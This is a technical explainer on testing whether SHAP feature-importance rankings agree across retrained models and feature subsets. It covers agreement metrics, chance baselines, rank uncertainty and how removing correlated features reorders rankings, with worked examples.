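# Checking that SHAP explanations stay consistent across models and feature subsets before deployment

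## What the consistency check is and what it is meant to add to accuracy

A consistency check tests whether different versions of a machine-learning model rely on the same inputs. Before deployment, developers can train several versions, rank each version's inputs by how much they contribute to its predictions, and see whether the same inputs rank highest each time. They do this in addition to measuring accuracy. The rankings come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method based on game theory that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. The check is used mainly with tabular data, where each row is a case (such as a patient, loan or shipment) and each column records something about it.

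Accuracy is not enough on its own because a model can predict well for a bad reason. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used only diagnostic billing codes from 422,534 admissions to train three models to predict which hospital patients would die before discharge. When tested on new patients, the models gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor about 97% of the time. Published models that drew on much more of the patient record had done worse. But hospitals finalise billing codes only after the stay ends, so a doctor who wants an early warning does not have them yet. The codes with the most weight included brain death and palliative care. The mistake is common. Of 92 published studies that used the same family of databases to predict an outcome of a hospital stay, 37 used codes from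 the stay itself.

A feature is one input variable, usually one column of the table. Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit past cases with known outcomes. Held-out accuracy is the model's score on cases that the developers kept back from training. "Accuracy" here covers any such score, including the 0.97 above. A model configuration is one complete choice of model class, settings, random seed, training sample and features.

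In the hospital study, the held-out patients came from the same database as the training patients, and their records already contained the same codes, entered after the fact. The score compares predictions with outcomes, regardless of how the model used the inputs to make those predictions. Relying on those codes therefore doesn't lower the score until the model is tested on records where they haven't been entered yet.

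*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) tested a model that predicted which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching those values unevenly while keeping their order does not affect which algorithm does better. It does change some of the model's input features. The model's R² (1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average) was 0.85 on ordinary test problems but 0.23 on stretched ones. A second model, limited to features that the stretching does not change, scored 0.45 on both. Anyone who chose between the two models on held-out accuracy on ordinary problems would have picked the wrong one. This failure, in which a model relies on information that helps during training but not in use, is called shortcut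 learning.

### How SHAP turns predictions into a ranking

If the score cannot reveal the route, something else has to, and for tabular models that is often SHAP. The mathematics behind it began as a way to divide up credit among people. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when she joins, taken over every group of colleagues that she could join. SHAP puts features in the place of employees and the model's prediction for one case in the place of profit. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

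$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when it is given this case's real values only for the features in $S$. The square bracket is the change in this average when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are revealed one at a time in random order.

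Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP fills in absent features with values drawn from a set of data rows called the background sample. Interventional SHAP draws these values without regard to how the absent features correlate with the present ones. Conditional SHAP takes the correlation into account, so it can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use.

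A small example (with invented numbers) shows the formula at work. Suppose a model predicts the chance that a borrower will default from two features, income and debt. With neither feature known, the average prediction is 0.30. For one applicant, filling in the real income alone moves it to 0.40, filling in the real debt alone moves it to 0.50, and with both the model predicts 0.70. With two features there are only two orders in which to reveal them, so each weight is one half:

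$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 - 0.30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70 - 0.50) = 0.15$$

$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50 - 0.30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70 - 0.40) = 0.25$$

The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the average prediction (0.30) and this applicant's prediction (0.70). The SHAP values for a prediction always add up to this difference, which is why each value is a share of that prediction.

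A share of one prediction is still a long way from a ranking for the whole model. To get there, practitioners compute SHAP values for many cases, drop the plus and minus signs, and take the mean for each feature. The result is the aggregate SHAP value. With two more applicants it might look like this:

| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Second applicant | −0.20 | +0.02 |
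| Third applicant | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| Aggregate SHAP value | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Income now ranks first, although debt mattered more for the first applicant. If the signs had been kept, the pushes up and down on income would nearly cancel, and debt would look more important. Without them, though, the ranking no longer shows in which direction a feature pushes. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, point out that SHAP's inventors clearly designed it to explain single predictions, and that the averaging came into wide use without any theoretical guarantee.

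### The check in four steps

With a ranking for each version of the model, the check itself is simple to state:

1. Train several model configurations. They may differ in random seed, model class or any other part of the configuration, including the feature subset, meaning the input variables that one version receives.
2. Compute aggregate SHAP values for each configuration and rank its features.
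3. Compare the features at the top of the rankings.
4. Judge whether they agree well enough, and decide what follows if they do not.

*Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026), which compares SHAP rankings across models that predict the diameter of spun fibres, treats comparable accuracy as necessary for a meaningful comparison. This makes sense because if one model predicts badly, its ranking is poor evidence about which features a good model needs.

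The second step needs the same cases and the same background sample throughout, or the comparison will mix differences between models with differences in the calculation. The latter can be large. In a credit example in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained one applicant's loan refusal twice with the same trained model, and the two lists of top three features did not overlap.

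Balfaqih and Arief (2026) carried out nearly the whole procedure in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*. They trained six models on 5,964 shipments of medical supplies, described by 47 features, to predict whether each shipment went by air or by surface. To compare explanations, they retrained every model on twenty random splits of the data and measured the Jaccard similarity of the top five features, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Among the better models, explanations stayed fairly consistent when the same kind of model was retrained, with an average similarity of 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for random forests, both of which combine many decision trees. Between different kinds of model, the average was only 0.44, about what two lists of five score when they share three features. One pair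 of models shared only one feature. Yet the six models had similar mean accuracy, from 83.3% to 86.8%.

The freight study gave every model the same features. *An Integrated Machine Learning Framework for Multi-Disease Prediction with Feature Selection* varied the features as well as the model. It applied SHAP to three kinds of tree-based model, each in a full version and two versions with fewer inputs, over five random seeds.

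### Why equally accurate models make the check seem worthwhile

The freight result is an instance of something general. The statistician Leo Breiman described it in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Several models can fit the same data about equally well and still imply different accounts of what drives the outcome. The Rashomon set is the collection of such models. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, give the formal version, which they credit to Fisher and colleagues (2019): all models of a given class whose error on the data is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model's error,

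$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^{*}) + \epsilon \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class, $L$ the error and $f^{*}$ the best model in it.

Collinearity, a strong correlation between input features, is a common reason for a large Rashomon set. If income and debt burden rise and fall together, a model can rely on either with almost no loss in performance. In one comparison in *CASHomon Sets* (2026), the importance of the same feature ranged from 0 (not important) to 1 (most important) among models that performed nearly equally well. *EvoXplain* (2025) reports that even logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum of the inputs, can produce explanations that fall into separate groups when it is trained repeatedly on the same data.

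Developers who have to deploy one model pick a single member of the Rashomon set, often by the accident of a random seed, and held-out accuracy gives them almost no reason to prefer it to the others. The choice matters because these models are not interchangeable. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows, with examples from medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and other fields, that models with equally strong held-out scores can behave very differently once deployed. The consistency check compares SHAP feature rankings across a sample of the set. If the members rank the same features highest, the ranking probably reflects the data and the task; if they don't, the explanation of the chosen model partly reflects chance in how that model was produced.

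A model's accuracy does not indicate how consistent its explanations are. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) ran a large comparison on tabular data and found no association between the accuracy of predictions and the stability of interpretations.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) distinguishes model-level explanations, which describe what one particular model learned, from population-level explanations, which describe what that kind of model tends to learn from the data. The consistency check concerns the population, so a deployed model may be sound even if similar models perform equally well using other features. The best reason to run the check when only one model will be deployed is that developers usually retrain or replace deployed models. As Apicella and colleagues note, the same person may then get a different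 decision from a model with the same score. The case for the check is much weaker for a model that nobody will ever retrain.

### Four claims that a pass might seem to support

The consistency check directly tests only whether the feature ranking is reproducible. Agreement between rankings is therefore not enough to conclude that the model is fine. That also depends on whether the ranking is faithful to the model, whether the model relies on sensible features, and whether those features matter in the world.

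Reproducibility here means that the ranking survives retraining and the other changes the developers chose to make. Gan and colleagues call this stability and explain that researchers use it as a substitute for checking interpretations directly, because nobody has a list of the true reasons to compare them with, whereas predictions can be compared with what happened. The argument is that an interpretation that changes a great deal under small disturbances is unlikely to be right. Stability doesn't show that an interpretation is right, however, since a wrong one can also be stable.

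An explanation is faithful if it names the features that the model in fact uses. (Caraker and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a ranking that follows the importance scores of one model, regardless of how good those scores are.) SHAP explanations can be unfaithful even though SHAP works by running the model itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function that plainly depends on a feature whose interventional SHAP value is zero for every case in the data. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on artificial combinations of values that never occur together, and the model's behaviour there can cancel out its behaviour on real cases. Faithfulness therefore needs its own test. In the freight study, Balfaqih and Arief replaced the top five SHAP features with their training averages, which moved the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared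 with 4.7 when they replaced five random features. This is good evidence that the top five matter as a group, but weaker evidence about their order.

Someone who knows the field has to judge whether the features are sensible, and the hospital models show that agreement between models helps little with this. Their random forest and gradient-boosted trees shared at least three of their top four codes: do-not-resuscitate status, palliative care and acute respiratory failure. (Those rankings came from each method's built-in importance scores, not from SHAP.) Nobody would have these codes in time to use them, so this was a case of leakage, in which the training data give away the answer.

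The claim about the world is the hardest to support. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One of the models, a set of readable rules, included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment, their risk is much higher. Logistic regression learned the same pattern from the data, and so did a newer kind of model two decades later. Doctors would have expected to see asthma in a list of top features, because it does matter in pneumonia, and a ranking without signs would not have shown them that the models had its effect backwards.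 The team decided against using the project's most accurate model, a neural network, on patients. They knew how to repair the asthma problem, but they worried that they could not see which other patterns of the same kind the network had learned.

The name "interventional SHAP" can wrongly suggest that SHAP values show real-world causes. Chen and colleagues explain that the intervention changes the model's inputs, not the things they represent. In the freight study, a destination in Nigeria pushed predictions strongly towards air transport. Balfaqih and Arief suggest port congestion and unreliable inland roads as possible reasons, but add that the SHAP values "establish no causal claim".

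## How agreement between feature rankings is measured

Once each version of a model has a feature ranking, developers need a score for how well the rankings agree. Several scores are available, and they can differ widely for the same pair of models. Most compare ranks instead of aggregate SHAP values. Ranks have no units, which helps when one model's SHAP values are in probabilities and another's are not. The distance between two sets of SHAP values can also be small even when the top features differ, as Hwang and colleagues point out. But ranks don't show the size of the gaps between features. A feature ranks one place above the next whether its SHAP value is slightly larger or ten times as large.

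Here are two invented models that predict loan default from the same ten features:

| Rank | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income | missed payments |
| 2 | debt | income |
| 3 | missed payments | age |
| 4 | savings | debt |
| 5 | age | savings |
| 6 | job tenure | weekday of application |
| 7 | loan purpose | phone type |
| 8 | region | region |
| 9 | phone type | loan purpose |
| 10 | weekday of application | job tenure |

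The top five features are the same in a different order, and model B has the bottom five in reverse.

### Five scores for one pair of rankings

Top-k Jaccard similarity shows whether two models have the same features in their top k. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two top-k sets,

$$J_k = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}$$

For the top five features, the score is a perfect 1, even though the models disagree about which feature matters most. The score depends heavily on k. For the same two models, it is 0 at k = 1, 0.33 at k = 2 and 0.5 at k = 3. Gan and colleagues computed their scores for k from 1 to 30, which is a sensible precaution because anyone who chooses k after seeing the results can often find a value that makes agreement look high.

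Average overlap also takes the order within the top k into account. It is the share of features in common at each depth $j$, averaged over all depths down to k:

$$AO_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{|A_j \cap B_j|}{j}$$

In the example, the shares are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1, so the average overlap is 0.58. A feature that both models rank first counts at every depth, while one that both rank fifth counts only at the last. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, proposed measures of this kind because a plain comparison of sets would treat two top-ten lists as very close even if their orders were reversed.

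Kendall's correlation uses the whole ranking. It shows how often two models agree on which of two features matters more. With $d$ features, $C$ pairs in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in opposite order,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Models A and B agree on the order of 31 of the 45 feature pairs and disagree on 14, so their tau is (31 − 14) / 45, or 0.38.

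Spearman's correlation has the same range but measures how far features move. If feature $i$ has rank $r_i$ in one model and $s_i$ in the other,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Because the rank differences are squared, one large change in rank counts for more than several small ones. Job tenure falls from sixth to tenth and adds 16 to the sum, while income falls from first to second and adds 1. The sum is 54, which gives a correlation of 0.67.

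Rank-biased overlap is a weighted version of average overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced for lists such as search results:

$$RBO = (1-p)\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} p^{\,j-1}\,\frac{|A_j \cap B_j|}{j}$$

Rank-biased overlap imagines a reader who goes down both lists from the top and, after each rank, continues with probability $p$, a number between 0 and 1 called the persistence. The score is the average agreement at the point where the reader stops. A small $p$ puts very high weight on the top of the ranking, and a large one spreads the weight further down (Corsi and Urbano, 2024, *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*). A score reported without its $p$ therefore means very little. For models A and B, the score is 0.31 with $p = 0.5$ and 0.77 with $p = 0.9$, counting agreement as complete beyond rank ten, where both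 lists end. Hwang and colleagues, who apply rank-biased overlap to SHAP, set $p$ to $1 - 1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features, which gives 0.9 for ten features.

| Score | Models A and B | If B's bottom five were in A's order | Average for two random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity, top five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Average overlap, top five | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0 |
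| Spearman's correlation | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With more than two versions of a model, the usual practice is to score every pair and take the mean. The mean can hide an outlier. If five of six versions have identical top-five sets and the sixth has no features in common with them, the mean Jaccard similarity is still 0.67, so the lowest pairwise score is worth reporting too.

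### Why a long tail distorts whole-list correlations

Kendall's correlation more than doubles when model B's bottom five features are put in model A's order, even though this changes nothing about the features that matter. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, found the same problem when he ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by several measures of importance. The number of incoming links and PageRank (the measure behind Google's original search engine) produced top-20 lists with 18 pages in common, but their Kendall correlation was only 0.75. Disorder at the bottom of the rankings had lowered the overall score, with a correlation of 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links.

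Correlation can also be high when two rankings agree in the tail but disagree at the top. Two of Vigna's other measures had no page in common in their top 20s, yet their correlation of 0.92 was the highest of all. The same could happen with SHAP. If two models with 40 features have the same top five in reverse order and rank the other 35 identically, Kendall's correlation is 0.97 and Spearman's is above 0.99.

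The order of unimportant features is often nearly arbitrary because their SHAP values are so similar. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran SHAP and other explanation methods 50 times on each prediction in a set, without changing the model. Overall, the scores of low-ranked features were harder to tell apart than those of high-ranked ones. They propose reporting the largest group of top-ranked features whose scores stay clearly separate from run to run. This gives developers a way to choose k from the data, but they tested it on explanations of single predictions, not aggregate rankings.

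Exact ties cause a related problem. Software that breaks ties by column order would list the tied features in the same order for every model, making the rankings seem to agree more than they do. In one example in *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2024), 31 of a model's 118 features had an aggregate SHAP value of exactly zero. Corsi and Urbano found this kind of inflation in search results when they broke ties by document number. One of their solutions is to average the agreement score over every possible order of the tied items.

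Vigna reduces the tail's influence with a version of Kendall's correlation that gives more weight to swaps near the top. For a consistency check, it is simpler to leave the tail out. Jaccard similarity and average overlap together show whether the models share their top features and agree on their order, and a whole-list correlation adds little to that.

### Agreement by chance

If two models each picked k of d features at random, they would share $k^2/d$ features on average, because each feature in one set has a $k/d$ chance of being in the other. For k = 5, the average is 1.25 shared features when there are 20 to choose from and 3.125 when there are 8. With eight features, two top-five sets must share at least two, because each leaves out only three. With seven features, they must share at least three, so their Jaccard similarity cannot fall below 3/7, or about 0.43.

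Some agreement is therefore unavoidable when there are few features, and a Jaccard similarity means little unless the number of features is also reported. The freight study's average of 0.44 between different kinds of model is far above chance for its 47 features, but it would be slightly below chance for eight.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, judged 15 published scores for sets of features against five requirements. Jaccard similarity failed only one of them, which is that random sets should get the same average score whatever their size. None of the 15 met all five, so they designed a score that does. For $M$ versions of a model it is

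$$\hat{\Phi} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f} s_f^2}{\frac{\bar{k}}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar{k}}{d}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,h_f(1-h_f)$$

where $h_f$ is the share of versions that have feature $f$ in their top set and $\bar{k}$ is the average size of the sets. The term $s_f^2$ is zero when all versions include the feature or all leave it out, and largest when they split evenly. The denominator is the average of these terms that random sets would produce. A score of 1 therefore means identical sets, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For two sets of equal size that share $m$ features, the formula reduces to

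$$\frac{m - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d}$$

which is the overlap beyond chance, divided by the most that it could be. The table applies it to two top-five sets that share four features. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.67 in every row.

| Number of features | Features shared by chance | Fewest they can share | Average Jaccard by chance | Chance-corrected score for four shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
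| 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 3.125 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 3.57 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from research on agreement between human raters, on which 0.73 is just short of excellent and 0.30 is poor. They also provide a confidence interval for the score, but it assumes that the $M$ sets are independent draws from the same process. That assumption is reasonable for one model retrained on many random samples of the data, but not for six kinds of model that a developer picked by hand.

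Spearman's correlation needs no correction for chance agreement. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings* that its average over random rankings is zero for any number of features. Rank-biased overlap does need the correction, because two random rankings of ten features score 0.65 on average with $p$ = 0.9. The 0.77 for models A and B is therefore only 0.12 above chance.

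### What counts as the same feature

The scores so far assume that both models were given the same features, which is not true when developers compare feature subsets. Suppose model C never receives income but ranks the other nine features exactly as model A does. Its top five are debt, missed payments, savings, age and job tenure. Model A has income in place of job tenure, so the Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or 0.67, although the two models rank all their shared features in the same order. Developers can fix this by deleting income from model A's ranking before taking its top five, which raises the similarity to 1. Similarly, when Gan and colleagues compare groupings of different samples, they use only the samples that appear in both.

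An absent feature has no rank. Giving it a SHAP value of zero or placing it last would treat it as unimportant, when the model could not use it at all. Fagin and colleagues' version of Kendall's measure, designed for top-k lists with different members, assumes that an item missing from a list ranks below everything on it. That assumption is correct for two models with the same inputs, because any feature outside the top five is sixth or lower, but it is wrong for a feature that one model never received. Rank-biased overlap also accepts lists with different members, but the missing income feature would lower the score from the first rank on.

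Comparing only shared features shortens the list, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Two subsets of 14 features from the same 20 may have only eight in common, and top-five sets from those eight will look similar regardless of what the models learned. The $d$ in the chance correction should therefore be the number of shared features, not the number in the full table.

Sometimes two models use different columns for nearly the same information, such as income and salary band. Every score described so far counts this as disagreement. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, give credit for such substitutes. The variant they recommend, SMA-Count, looks at the features that appear in only one of two sets. It counts how many of those in set $A$ have a close match among those in set $B$, does the same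 in the other direction, and adds the smaller count, $c$, to the number of shared features:

$$\frac{|A \cap B| + c - E}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|} - E}$$

Here $E$ is the average of $|A \cap B| + c$ for random sets of the same sizes. It has to be simulated because it depends on which features resemble each other. In their tests on real data, Bommert and Rahnenführer treated two features as a match if their absolute correlation was at least 0.9. If two top-five sets share three features, and one also has income where the other has salary band, the adjusted overlap is four. Using the smaller count prevents several near-copies of a feature in one set from all being counted as matches for a single feature in the other.

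The adjustment works feature by feature, so it misses cases where one group of features carries the same information as another. For example, debt and income together determine the debt-to-income ratio, but neither is necessarily strongly correlated with it. Relying on the adjusted score alone is also risky because two features that are correlated in the training data may stop being correlated later, for instance if the lender redraws its salary bands, and then it matters a great deal which one the model uses. Reporting the score with and without credit for substitutes shows how much of the disagreement comes from collinearity.

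The reverse problem arises when two models both rank a feature highly but use it in opposite ways. Aggregate SHAP values have no sign, so none of these scores can detect it. Developers can check whether each shared top feature's SHAP values tend to rise or fall as the feature rises, and count the feature as shared only if the direction matches in both models. Bommert and Rahnenführer describe an earlier score for lists of genes that works this way. If higher age raises predicted risk in model A and lowers it in model B, only four of their top five features match, and the Jaccard similarity falls from 1 to 0.67. The check works best for features whose effect runs in one direction. If risk is high for both the youngest and the oldest borrowers, age has no single direction, and developers have to compare the two models' curves of SHAP value against age. For a categorical feature such as region,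 they can compare the average SHAP value of each category.

### A baseline from shuffled labels

The formula for chance agreement assumes that every feature is equally likely to rank in the top $k$. But features differ in ways unrelated to the outcome, such as how many distinct values they have and whether they nearly duplicate another feature. If these differences make certain features rank highly in any model, two models can share more than $k^2/d$ top features on average without having learned anything about the outcome.

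Retraining on shuffled labels gives a more realistic baseline. Developers shuffle the outcome column so that each case receives another case's outcome, retrain every model configuration with the same settings, and score the agreement between the new rankings. They repeat this many times and compare the results with the original score. The features and the correlations between them stay exactly as they were, and only their link with the outcome is gone. If the real score is higher than all of 99 shuffled ones, the probability of such a result without any real link is about 1 in 100. Gan and colleagues mention earlier work that used shuffled labels to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influence a neural network. (Other baselines use random explanations instead of retrained models, such as the Mallows and Dirichlet models of Hwang and colleagues.)

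If all configurations get the same shuffled labels, their rankings can agree because the models have fitted the same accidental patterns, which also happens when real models share a training set. If each configuration gets its own shuffle, any agreement beyond chance must come from the features and the method. Using the same shuffle is the fairer comparison for models that share their training data, while separate shuffles help to explain a high baseline. Some models will learn nothing from the shuffled labels and predict the same value for everyone, which makes every SHAP value zero, so ties need to be broken at random.

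Beating this baseline shows that the link between features and outcome contributes to the agreement, but that link may still be unreliable. The hospital billing codes would probably pass this test easily, because they do predict death in the data.

### How certain each rank is

Two rankings may also disagree only because the ranks are uncertain, since another sample of cases would give slightly different aggregate SHAP values. Neuhof and Benjamini show this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from seven features. They kept the model fixed and repeatedly computed aggregate SHAP values from samples of 50 cases. The working-day feature ranked just above the month in 69% of the samples and just below it in 29%.

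Their method gives each feature a range of plausible ranks. It compares every pair of features with a paired t-test, which asks whether the average difference between their absolute SHAP values on the same cases is larger than chance would explain. Because there are many pairs, it then applies a stricter standard to each test. If rank 1 is the most important (Neuhof and Benjamini number from the other end), the range for a feature is

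$$\bigl[\,1 + \text{number of features clearly above it},\;\; d - \text{number clearly below it}\,\bigr]$$

In a ranking of ten, a feature with two others clearly above it and five clearly below it has a range of 3 to 5. The ranges are designed so that, at a 90% level, there is at least a 90% chance that all of them contain the ranks their features would have with unlimited cases. In most simulations the figure was close to 100%, so the ranges are wider than necessary. In the example with 118 features, each of the 31 with a SHAP value of zero had a range of 88 to 118, which is another reason to ignore the order of the lowest-ranked features.

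The ranges help separate real disagreements from noise. If model A ranks debt above savings and model B does the opposite, the swap deserves attention only if the features' ranges are separate in both models. The method also gives a more cautious top-k set, which includes every feature whose range reaches the top k and so may have more than k features.

These ranges show only how much the ranks vary with the choice of cases to explain for one fixed model, not how much they would change if developers retrained it. Neuhof and Benjamini adapt the method to retraining by using one importance score per retrained model instead of one per case. They demonstrate it on criminal reoffending data with permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts when one column is shuffled. They compare 10 retrained models with 40, and many ranks remained uncertain with 10. A consistency check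 based on three or four versions of a model can therefore detect large disagreements, but it provides little evidence about whether the fourth- and fifth-ranked features are in the right order.

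## How SHAP rankings move when features are removed and the model is retrained

Removing a feature and retraining the model can change the SHAP ranking of the remaining features, even with unlimited data and no randomness in training. Developers who compare feature subsets need to know how much reordering to expect, or they may mistake a normal change for a fault in the model.

### Simulated absence and real removal

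SHAP simulates a feature's absence by filling in other values for it, without changing the trained model. In a consistency check with feature subsets, developers delete the feature's column and train a new model, which can compensate by relying more on the other features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses this difference to help classify 26 explanation methods. SHAP averages features out of one model, while some other methods train a separate model for each subset.

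*REFRESH* (Sharma, Lecue and colleagues, 2023) uses an extreme case to show how the effect of removing a feature and retraining can differ from what SHAP values suggest. Two features are perfectly correlated, and a model uses only the first, so the second has an interventional SHAP value of zero. Subtracting the first feature's SHAP values from the predictions suggests that the model would have no useful information without it. Yet a new model trained on the second feature alone would make the same predictions as the old one.

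REFRESH is a method for finding feature subsets that make a model fairer or more robust, without training a new model for every candidate. It estimates what a model would predict without certain features by subtracting their SHAP values from the full model's predictions. Sharma and colleagues tested these estimates on 307,511 loan records with 466 features, retraining the model and comparing its actual accuracy with the estimate. When they removed one feature from a group of correlated ones, the estimated accuracy was always too low, because the retrained model could rely more on another feature in the group, giving it a higher SHAP value than before. When they removed the whole group, the estimates were fairly close to the actual accuracy.

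*Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) reports the same thing in a smaller experiment, which repeatedly removed the top SHAP feature and retrained the model. Removing the first feature, alcohol, lowered the model's score by only 0.0097, apparently because the second, density, was also closely associated with the outcome.

### An example with three features

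Suppose an outcome depends on three features, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

$$Y = 1.0\,X_1 + 0.8\,X_2 + 1.2\,X_3 + \text{noise}$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, and $X_3$ is independent of both. A linear regression has enough data to recover the coefficients exactly.

For a linear model, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the interventional SHAP value as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean:

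$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

The average distance of a standard normal variable from its mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.798, so each aggregate SHAP value is 0.798 times the absolute coefficient. $X_3$ ranks first at 0.96, then $X_1$ at 0.80 and $X_2$ at 0.64.

If a developer drops $X_2$ and retrains the model, the ranking changes. For a given value of $X_1$, $X_2$ is on average 0.8 times that value, so the new model adds the effect of $X_2$ to the coefficient of $X_1$, which becomes 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.64. This raises the aggregate SHAP value of $X_1$ to 1.31, ahead of $X_3$. If the developer drops $X_1$ instead, the coefficient of $X_2$ doubles to 1.6, and $X_2$ ranks first.

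| Features in the model | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Explainable variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.80 | 0.64 | **0.96** | 100% |
| Without $X_2$ | **1.31** | – | 0.96 | 95% |
| Without $X_1$ | – | **1.28** | 0.96 | 92% |

Each feature comes first in one of the three models, although all three models are nearly as accurate as each other. The explainable variance, meaning the variance of $Y$ without the noise, is

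$$1.0^2 + 0.8^2 + 2(1.0)(0.8)(0.8) + 1.2^2 = 4.36$$

A model retrained without $X_2$ loses only the part of $X_2$'s effect that $X_1$ cannot predict, which is 0.8² × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.23, or about 5% of the total. The rankings still disagree when we compare only the shared features, because $X_1$ and $X_3$ swap places.

Simulating the removal of $X_2$ by averaging it out overstates the loss. The original model then predicts $1.0X_1 + 1.2X_3$, with the coefficient of $X_1$ still at 1.0. The loss appears to be 0.64, or 15% of the explainable variance, which is nearly three times the loss after retraining. If both correlated features are removed, simulation and retraining agree on a loss of 67%, because $X_3$ cannot replace either of them. This is why REFRESH works better with whole groups of correlated features.

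Conditional SHAP fills in $X_2$ with values that fit the known value of $X_1$. The average prediction is then $1.64X_1 + 1.2X_3$, exactly the same as the retrained model's. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) explains that this holds in general for models that are optimal under squared error. Real models are not optimal, and in their survey of SHAP algorithms, Chen and colleagues find it unsatisfying to explain a model using separately trained ones. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) accept that a retrained model may differ in more ways than the missing feature, for example because training can be random. They argue that retraining and filling in values conditionally can still estimate the same population quantity.

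Even a weak correlation can change the ranking. If the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is $\rho$, the coefficient of $X_1$ becomes $1.0 + 0.8\rho$ when $X_2$ is removed, which exceeds 1.2 when $\rho$ is above 0.25. Developers who only check pairs with correlations above 0.7 or 0.9 would miss many pairs that can reorder a ranking.

Removing one feature can also make another less important. Suppose the effect of $X_2$ is −0.8 instead of 0.8. The full model has the same aggregate SHAP values as before, but without $X_1$, the coefficient of $X_2$ becomes −0.8 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0, and $X_2$ drops out of the ranking. The two effects cancel, so $X_2$ is useful only in a model that also includes $X_1$.

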